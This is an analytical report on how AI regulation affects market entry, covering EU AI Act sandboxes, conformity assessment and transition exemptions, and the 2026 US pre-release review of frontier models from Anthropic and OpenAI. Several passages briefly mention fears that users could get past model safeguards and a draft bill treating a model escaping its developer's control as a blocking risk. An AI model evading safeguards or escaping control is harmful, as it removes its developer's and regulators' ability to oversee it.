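The European Commission adopted detailed rules for the sandboxes on November 10, 2026, and they appear on the Norwegian legal site Europalov as *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026). According to their preamble, leaving a sandbox is not an approval to sell and gives no presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards does get that presumption, so an exit report is the weaker credential.

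An exit report may also have little to speed up. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) indicates that, among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, currently involve notified bodies. Providers of the others assess themselves, so for them the main benefits of a sandbox are advice and some legal protection. The Act exempts participants from its fines if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any damage they cause.

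Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, any provider that meets the criteria can join a sandbox, authorities must decide on applications within three months, and sandboxes must keep up with demand. The Commission's rules, however, let an authority consider its own resources when deciding how many firms to accept. If places are scarce, officials become gatekeepers, a danger Hester Peirce of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned about in 2018.

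Admission to an EU sandbox could be a weaker signal to investors than admission in Britain because of the selection criteria. EU authorities consider how novel a system is and whether it serves the public interest, but also whether the project raises unsettled legal questions and how much others in the sector would learn from the answers. A firm might therefore get in because its legal position is unclear, which is unlikely to reassure investors. The criteria also favour the projects from which rivals can learn most.

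How much rivals learn depends on what the authorities publish. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, writes in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the lessons are available to all AI innovators. The exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree, so a firm can keep the details of its case private.

The European Commission's *Article 62* gives priority access to sandboxes to small firms with a registered office or branch in the EU, although other small firms may still enter. National sandboxes are free for small firms apart from exceptional costs, while larger firms may have to pay the authority's costs for their participation. In 2026 legislators added a priority for small mid-caps, but it applies only to a sandbox that the Commission's AI Office may set up for the systems it supervises. These are mostly products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose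 model, or AI inside very large online platforms, and few small mid-caps make either.

### Which AI sandboxes are open

When the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern surveyed the 27 member states in August 2025, only Spain had an AI Act sandbox in operation. Five others were setting theirs up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, cites that survey and still describes Spain as the most advanced. The Spanish sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. By December the authority had learned enough from them to publish compliance guidelines that firms outside the sandbox can also use.

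In July 2026 legislators gave countries another year, until August 2, 2027, to get a sandbox running. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect four months later. If a country opens its sandbox on the last day, a firm there could wait three months for a decision, test for six months as British firms did, and finish in May 2028, five months after the rules take effect. A firm that had been through the Spanish sandbox would have received its exit report long before then.

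A firm admitted to a sandbox could use its report anywhere in the EU, because participation has the same legal effect in every member state. Firms may therefore have a reason to look for the easiest sandbox, as Marcelin warns. Some authorities will have more staff and money than others, so the quality of their advice may vary. The Commission's rules set common criteria and templates to limit this.

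Sandboxes in other fields may soon become more common in the EU. On December 4, 2026, member states agreed on common principles for them, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. They come from a Commission proposal that *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes as non-binding.

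Marcelin notes that the UK and Norway had AI sandboxes before the EU did. The British medicines regulator has also run the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, since 2024. In the United States, individual states run the sandboxes. Utah's 2024 AI law lets a state office relax rules for a company while it tests a product. In January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, a start-up, could use AI to renew some prescriptions under that scheme. A Texas law that took effect the same month allows tests of up to 36 months.

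This kind of relief gives a firm more than an EU exit report does, because it lets the firm offer a service that state law would otherwise forbid. Until the state makes a similar agreement with a rival, only that firm can offer the service.

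## Conformity assessment and transition rules in the EU AI Act

A firm that leaves an EU sandbox with a good exit report still has to complete a conformity assessment if its system is high-risk. Most providers will do this assessment themselves, so they can't get ahead of rivals by obtaining official approval first. The date of a product's first sale matters much more under the Act's transition rules, which exempt most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect.

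### The path through Article 43

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the type of conformity assessment depends mainly on why a system counts as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or biometrics (identifying or classifying people by their physical traits). Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that an outside body must assess under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys.

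Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, lay out the choices as a decision path in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. The version below adds the changes that legislators made in July 2026.

| Type of system | Assessment | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III use, but no material influence on decisions | None, because the system is not high-risk | The provider, which records its reasons |
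| Annex III use other than biometrics | Internal control | The provider |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometrics, without those standards | Audit of quality management and technical documentation | A notified body |
| Part of a medical device, toy or other Annex I product | The product's existing procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |

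Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably not be classed as high-risk, while software that ranks the applicants would be. The provider makes that judgement itself, but officials can ask to see its reasoning.

In internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system (its procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and dealing with problems after sale) meets the Act's requirements. The provider then checks the product's technical documentation against the rules on risk management, training data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and confirms that it built the product as documented. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that many EU products carry, and registers the product in an EU database. Officials can demand the documentation later, but nobody outside the company has to review it before the first sale.

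A notified body audits the quality management system and keeps auditing it after the AI system is sold. It also examines the technical documentation, with access to the training data, and can run its own tests.

A company that puts AI into a medical device can have the body that already assesses its devices check the AI requirements in the same procedure. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside body if it applies harmonised standards in full. The European Union kept that option in Regulation 2026/1744, its July amendment to the AI Act, but only for manufacturers that also apply standards covering every AI requirement. The regulation also took machinery out of this combined procedure. Machinery law will set equivalent requirements for AI in machines, and the laws for cars and aircraft will do the same for AI in those sectors.

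Jacobs and colleagues object that the Act relies too heavily on older product laws. Those laws determine which products need outside checks, and therefore which AI counts as high-risk, but they barely address risks specific to AI.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can describe the expected changes in its technical documentation, and changes within that description need no new assessment. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way, but the FDA reviews them, whereas under internal control the provider approves its own plan.

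Certificates from notified bodies also expire, after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products. A biometrics firm that is certified early must therefore be reassessed to keep its certificate.

### What self-assessment does to a head start

A hiring-software company that assesses itself doesn't wait for a regulator, so it gains nothing from being familiar to one. Its head start over a rival depends only on how fast each company works. It gets no exclusivity, and it doesn't open a path for followers as Heartflow did for Elucid. Its technical documentation stays confidential and the Act has no equivalent of a predicate, so each follower has to do all the work itself.

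Self-assessment may still help well-known firms, because buyers can't learn much from a CE mark based on the seller's own assessment. Employers and other buyers also have their own duties when they use a high-risk system, and Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that they can't pass this risk on to the vendor. A cautious personnel department might therefore choose a supplier with a large legal team over an unknown one. An early entrant would benefit from this only if it had become large or well known in the meantime.

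Being early could bring a more direct advantage in two places, the writing of harmonised standards and the queue for notified bodies.

### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical instructions. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them, reviews them and cites the ones it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Two of the organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write the standards for AI.

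Work on the standards is late. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures adopted that October. If the public consultation on a draft goes well, CEN and CENELEC now skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. They also assigned a small group of already active experts to finish six delayed drafts.

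The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that providers have been able to rely on it for the presumption of conformity since October 14. The cybersecurity standard only went out for consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication for January 2027.

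Companies that send people to JTC 21 see the drafts first and can argue for requirements that suit the way they already work. Sources disagree about how far industry dominates the committee. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) wrote that industry still made up the majority of participants, with more than 200 experts listed. According to Euronews (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society accounted for only 9% of members. But the Commission later cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

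The figures are hard to reconcile. A questionnaire counts only the people who answer it, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients. Outsiders can't check the experts' affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission made the statement about the questionnaire in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and had opened an inquiry in September 2025. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

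Small firms do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents them, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The association receives about €1.65 million a year from the EU for all its work on standards. According to the Commission, groups like it still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

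Seeing the drafts early probably gives a company little advantage. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were about to open EN 18286 to public comment, nine months before they published it and more than two years before any provider has to comply. The content of a standard could matter for longer. If it matches a large company's existing procedures, that company has little to change, while a new entrant has to build the procedures from scratch.

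Some early movers may have to redo part of their work. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, does not satisfy the Act because it rests on a different understanding of risk. Companies that certified early under the standard could reasonably have expected otherwise, but their certification gives them no presumption of conformity.

### The queue for notified bodies

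Suppose a notified body can assess five systems a month and 60 providers apply at once. The last provider waits a year while rivals cleared earlier sell systems that may be no better. A lead that short made no difference to pioneers' market share in Cha and Yu's drug data, but AI buyers who sign long contracts during that year might be hard to win over later.

A body can assess AI systems only after a national authority designates it. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most member states were behind schedule in naming their authorities a week before the deadline of August 2, 2025. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* found the same problem with the authorities responsible for bodies that assess AI medical devices. Legislators cited the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules in 2026.

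Regulation 2026/1744 is meant to speed up the designation of assessment bodies. Bodies that already assess medical devices or toys can apply for product and AI designations together if the product law provides for a single application. Since July 27, 2026 they have also been able to assess the AI in those products, subject to some conditions, but they must apply for a full AI designation by January 28, 2028. According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months. It would then lapse about six months before the rules for regulated products begin in August 2028, and bodies still waiting for designation at that point would have to turn customers away.

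Biometrics firms can't use this shortcut because their systems don't fall under an older product law. They need notified bodies with a new designation for biometric systems. Designations will also specify the technology, with separate codes for image-processing systems and generative AI, so a firm with an unusual product may have fewer bodies to choose from.

The late standards add to the demand. A biometrics firm can assess itself only if standards, or substitutes called common specifications, cover everything the Act requires. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications at that stage. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, biometrics firms will have to use a notified body for every new system they sell to private customers. (Public authorities assess the systems meant for police, immigration and asylum services.)

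The Commission's AI Office will be responsible for any outside assessment of the systems it supervises. It will pass the work to notified bodies, and the provider will pay them directly.

The EU has already had a shortage of assessors for medical devices. Too few notified bodies were designated under its 2017 device law, so in 2023 legislators extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. The extension gave companies already on the market more time under the old rules, while new devices needed a certificate under the 2017 law from the start.

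### Systems already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts older systems until their design changes significantly, though the Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, still apply to them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design never changes, but systems for private customers have no such deadline.

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. It also moved the cut-off for the exemption, which had been August 2, 2026 for both groups, to the new starting dates. Providers of stand-alone systems got 16 more months to put exempt products on sale, and makers of regulated products got two more years. The extra time affects competition by adding more than a year of new products to the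 exempt group, although Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time.

The preamble also allows a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off to keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company could sell one copy in November 2027 and ten thousand in 2028, and all of them would be exempt.

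This rule suits scanners better than software. A hiring tool that customers use through a website has no separate units, and its maker may update it every week. The preamble to the original Act treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But whether a modification is substantial depends on whether the change was foreseen in the first assessment, and an exempt product was never assessed. Its maker apparently can't protect later updates by describing them in advance. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modifications, which may clarify which changes count.

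Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to document the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, whether or not anyone changes them. Since developers replace their leading models within months, few of the commercially important models in 2027 will have benefited from the extra time. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video and were on sale before August 2, 2026 got a shorter extension, until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output as artificial.

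### Two identical hiring tools

Two hypothetical companies, Hazel and Rowan, make identical software that ranks job applicants. Hazel sells its first copy on November 2, 2027, a month before the cut-off, and Rowan sells its first on January 2, 2028, a month after it.

| | Hazel | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements before the first sale | None | All of them, with a self-assessment and registration |
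| Copies sold in 2028 and later | Exempt while the design is unchanged | Must meet the requirements |
| Private employers that use the tool | No duties under the high-risk rules | Must oversee it, monitor it and tell their workers about it |
| Major redesign in 2029 | Must meet all the requirements for the first time | Needs a new assessment if the original did not foresee the change |
| Sales to public authorities | Must comply by August 2, 2030 | Already compliant |

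The exemption also benefits Hazel's customers, because Article 111 covers a system's "operators", which in the Act include employers that use the system. Hazel's customers don't have to keep the tool's logs or assign trained people to oversee it, as Rowan's customers do. Rowan can advertise that its product meets the Act's requirements, which might attract employers who worry about discrimination claims.

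Hazel's advantage comes from launching before the cut-off, not from launching before Rowan. A tool on sale since 2019 gets the same exemption, and a tool launched even a day after the cut-off is treated like Rowan's. The two companies entered only two months apart, and the evidence from drug markets suggests that order of entry matters little when the gap is that short. If Hazel were still ahead in 2032, the exemption would be a likely reason.

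Researchers could make the same comparison between real products first sold just before and just after December 2, 2027. They would have to account for companies choosing when to launch, because a firm that rushes a product out in November may differ from one that waits, and its product may be less finished.

Hazel keeps the exemption for as long as it can avoid making a significant change to its product. If its tool runs on another company's general-purpose model and that company retires the model, Hazel will have to switch to a new one, which could well count as a significant change. A maker that controls its own model can keep the exemption for longer, but its product will become outdated.

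### What compliance costs a small firm

According to Mills, the Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system for certain high-risk systems. If Rowan sells €1 million of software a year, that is 2.4–4.0% of its annual sales. For a company with annual sales of €200 million, it is about 0.01–0.02%.

A firm with no quality management system faces much higher costs. Renda and colleagues estimated in a 2021 study for the Commission that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. Setup alone would take 19–33% of Rowan's first-year sales. A company that already has such a system, as most medical device makers do, would only need to extend it. Companies with several AI products can also spread the cost across them.

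The 2021 estimate predates most of the help that small firms now get. Regulation 2026/1744 lets small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) comply with parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for firms with fewer than ten employees. This simplification does not cover firms with partner or linked enterprises, so a start-up can lose it if a large corporation owns a big enough stake. SMEs and small mid-caps can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

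Smaller companies also face lower maximum fines. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, and now for small mid-caps, the limit is whichever is lower, so an SME with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000.

These concessions reduce the paperwork and the penalties, but the firm still has to test its system, control the quality of its data and arrange human oversight to the same standard as everyone else. They also apply to both early and late entrants. Hazel can use them if it redesigns its tool, so they do not close the gap that the exemption creates between Hazel and Rowan.

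### What the GDPR did to web vendors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is an example of how EU compliance rules can affect market concentration. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began on May 25, 2018, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the relative concentration of the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from vendors that used personal data, and from the larger relative shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

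Concentration can rise this way even if every vendor loses customers. Suppose one large vendor serves 600 websites and four small ones serve 100 each. If the large vendor loses 5% of its websites and each small one loses 30%, the total number of website-vendor connections falls 15%, from 1,000 to 850, but the large vendor's share grows from 60% to 67%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises 19%, from 4,000 to about 4,770.

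The study shows that large vendors had an advantage but gives no evidence that being first helped. Vendors didn't need clearance, and the law took effect for all of them on the same day, so none could get ahead by passing a review early. Websites were responsible for the personal data they shared with vendors, and they may have trusted large vendors more to comply. Employers that use high-risk AI will also have their own duties under the AI Act.

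By the end of 2018, the changes in vendor use and concentration had faded overall but persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely. High-risk AI will also get close attention from regulators, so the advertising result may be the better guide to what happens after December 2027.

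## United States review of frontier models before release

In the summer of 2026, US officials decided when customers could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They did so without an equivalent of the EU's Article 43 or any statute setting out what a developer must prove before releasing a frontier model. They stopped Anthropic first, so its case is a fair test of whether going first through an unsettled process helps or hurts a company.

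### Seven weeks in the summer of 2026

Government testing began as a cooperative arrangement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Anthropic had already chosen to limit access to its strongest system, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It shared the model with a small group of companies and institutions in April, and about 200 firms had access by June.

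The executive order of June 2 gave agencies 60 days to set up a more formal process. They had to write a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Only those models would go through the voluntary review of up to 30 days. Developers would then release them to "trusted partners" chosen together with officials before offering them to everyone. Within days, OpenAI promised to take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

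The government first stopped a model before any of this existed. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos type with added safeguards, and was preparing Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, for its invited group. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Officials feared that people could get past the safeguards and misuse the models. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for all its customers (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

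Anthropic objected that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever defeat, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It still negotiated with the government, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers could use it again on July 1.

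At the administration's request, OpenAI first offered its new model, GPT-5.6, only as a preview to customers the government had approved. It announced the preview on June 26, the day of Lutnick's letter, and released the model generally on July 9. On July 21, Google said it had also given the government a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

### A framework only participants can read

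The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, The Next Web reported, but officials would not describe its contents. Staff went through it with the industry the next day. Only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Reports disagree about how many companies are involved. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies at the August meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) names most of the same large firms, plus Google, but also cites an unnamed source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

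Nolan gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. It reportedly covers models that are closed (customers can use them but can't download them), state of the art and a risk to national security. Officials have not clearly defined "state of the art" or "a risk to national security". Under the framework, developers should submit a model as close to launch as possible, and a mix of administration officials reviews it. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it.

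That last rule could matter more to a developer than delayed sales. Leading companies use their newest models to write code and run research, so a month without one slows work on its successor.

On September 29 President Trump hosted the industry's leaders and published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its main themes as independent audits and stronger internal controls. The accord is voluntary and provides no way for uninvited companies to join, though they can still hire auditors.

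### What going first cost Anthropic

Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days before the government lifted the controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took 13 days to go from the announcement of its limited preview to general release. Stern found a difference in the same direction in medical devices, where pioneers waited longer than followers. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and the two delays are measured from different events, because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. OpenAI may also have held GPT-5.6 back for some days before announcing anything.

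The five-day difference is small because officials slowed both companies at once. If OpenAI had been free to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone in mid-June, it could have sold a new model to customers who had just lost Fable 5. Instead, Fable 5 returned eight days before GPT-5.6 reached the general public. Throughout, Anthropic's customers could still buy older models from Anthropic and other companies.

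If Fable 5 had a commercial life of about six months, the 18-day gap would be a tenth of it. Some customers probably moved their work to other suppliers during that time, and a company that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model may not come back. Any estimate of the loss is a guess without spending data. With that data, an analyst could compare Anthropic's share of business customers' AI spending in May, late June and September, and check whether the customers who had used Fable 5 most heavily were the most likely to leave.

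Investors, at least, didn't treat the episode as crippling. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. After its first day of public trading in November, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Much else happened to Anthropic between those dates, so the rise rules out a disaster but can't show how much the 18 days hurt it.

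### What later companies could learn

A De Novo grant for a medical device gives later makers of similar devices a public list of requirements, but the Fable case produced no such list. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that when the controls ended, it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department. Developers outside the talks therefore learned that the government might stop a model, but not what they could do to prevent that.

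OpenAI was negotiating with the same administration in the same two weeks, but it was better placed because it launched to approved customers first and so avoided having to withdraw a model people were already using. Google seems to have learned a similar lesson when it handed over 3.5 Flash Cyber early, although it had agreed to testing in May and might have done so anyway.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that nobody knew what the requirements were. He has since joined OpenAI. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a newcomer than for the companies that dealt with officials in June. Anthropic could send a co-founder to see a cabinet secretary, but a start-up with a strong model and no contacts in Washington would first have to find out whether the NSA considered its model covered, and officials have classified the threshold.

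Going first gave Anthropic one advantage, a hand in writing the next rules. When Fable 5 came back, the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and on a shared plan for responding to them. If officials adopt that scale, Anthropic will already have built its procedures around it, but so will its three partners, two of which compete with it in frontier models. The arrangement is closer to the committee that drafts the EU's AI standards than to a patent, which would give one company exclusive rights.

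### The value of approval

Approval could still be valuable, regardless of who gets it first. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who stay out of the voluntary process may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The order also lets officials make covered models available to federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks. Buyers like these rarely have staff who can evaluate a model, so they may take participation in the review as a sign of quality.

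Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs worry about this. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid the 30-day wait, which should help them catch up. But they also can't point to a government review, so cautious customers may switch to closed models they regard as "government-approved". Which effect is stronger will depend on the buyer. A regional hospital might care a lot about the review, while a software company choosing a cheap model to run on its own machines has little reason to.

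Two facts weaken the idea that approval protects the company that obtains it. First, approval isn't exclusive. OpenAI had it in some form on the same day Anthropic got Mythos 5 partly back. The longest plausible lead from this episode is a few days, whereas Cha and Yu found that even a one-year lead made no difference to a pioneer drug's market share. Second, one agency's approval doesn't bind another. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and the Commerce Department's clearance in June didn't reverse that.

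Some customers also got a head start. Before June, Anthropic's group of Mythos users included Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, which could search their own products for flaws before attackers had a tool as good. Once officials help choose the trusted partners, they also influence which companies get that protection early. It is unclear who the partners are or whether they could include a foreign government.

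The evidence from the summer suggests that companies that deal regularly with the government have an advantage, and that going first among them adds little. Being in that group is partly a result of size, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the market before the reviews began.

### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

Several people want Congress to replace these arrangements with law, and the FDA is the obvious model. Daniel Carpenter, whose theory of drug review explains why early products get quicker decisions, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on the results of a set of minimum tests. Under such a system, every developer of a frontier model, new or established, would have to run the required tests and wait for a licence.

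Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug approval system would transfer well to AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers keep altering a model after release and customers adapt it, so it is hard to define what the regulator has licensed. Regulators can use trials to estimate how often a drug causes harm, but they have no such rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. A model can also harm people who never used it, and responsibility for that harm is divided among the companies that train, adapt and deploy the model. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that regulators should experiment with lighter forms of AI regulation and learn from them, and that better testing methods might remove some of the obstacles.

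Their objections are relevant to market entry as well as safety. If nobody can say what testing is sufficient, each applicant has to argue its case with the agency, as makers of the first high-risk devices did. Established developers would do this more often and with more staff.

### The bills in Congress

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a safety framework and half-yearly risk reports, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

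The rules clearly do not cover small developers. A company with $30 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold on a research budget of $600 million would have no obligations. But the spending test covers serious challengers earlier than the revenue test does. If the same company raised its research budget to $1.1 billion to compete with the leaders, the rules would apply in full while its revenue was still $30 million. If compliance then cost $10 million a year, the company would spend a third of its revenue on it, compared with 0.02% for a rival earning $50 billion. It would spend under 1% of its research budget, which is probably the fairer comparison for a company funded by investors.

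*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US bills often use a high computing threshold, together with limits based on cost or revenue. The EU sets its threshold lower and can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require outside evaluators, held to official standards, to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Trahan wants oversight to come from a civilian agency whose decisions the public can see and question, not from the national security agencies that run the current review.

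In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. But the evaluators would certify themselves, and the developer could pay them directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it.

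Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The size of the harm is in line with California's laws and other federal bills, but the court requirement is unusual. If it also applied to export controls, it would have prevented what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, or at least forced the department to prove its case first.

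### Too weak, or too convenient?

Safety advocates attacked the October draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the court would give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and deny the department any power to set standards later.

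Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic had described the same danger, which it called "evaluator shopping", in its June framework. It suggested that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and raised the possibility of licensing evaluators. The October draft includes neither safeguard.

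Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on security inside AI companies and its ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Loose rules on evaluators both help and hurt new entrants. A start-up could quickly find an affordable evaluator instead of queuing for one of a few licensed firms, as biometrics companies may have to do in the EU. But customers would learn almost nothing from a cheap audit that every developer can buy, so they would rely on the company names they already know.

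In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes that developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would apply to a company's own research, whereas the 30 days in the June order delay a release.

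| Proposal | Which firms it covers | What a new entrant would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Current voluntary framework | Developers of closed models that officials judge to be state of the art and a security risk | Find out whether its model counts, then offer it to the government for up to 30 days |
| FDA-style approval, as Carpenter and Ezell describe it | Every developer of a frontier model | Run the required tests and wait for a licence |
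| Anthropic's June framework | Developers above the computing threshold that also pass the revenue or spending test | Nothing until it crosses the thresholds, then publish its risk assessments and hire an evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Undergo an assessment by an evaluator who meets official standards |
| Anthropic's October draft | Frontier developers | Hire a registered, self-certified evaluator; it needs no approval before release |
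| Amodei's November plan | Frontier developers | Accept outside tests and evaluators on site, and wait before using a much stronger model in research |

The wait's effect on competition depends on what "much stronger" means. Suppose one company leads another by 90 days, and a 75-day wait delays a model's release by the full 75 days. If the standard is the best model from any company, only the leader has to wait, and its lead shrinks to 15 days. If the standard is the company's own previous model, both have to wait, and the lead stays at 90 days. A newcomer would be worst off under the second standard if its first strong model counted as "much stronger" because it had no earlier model for comparison.

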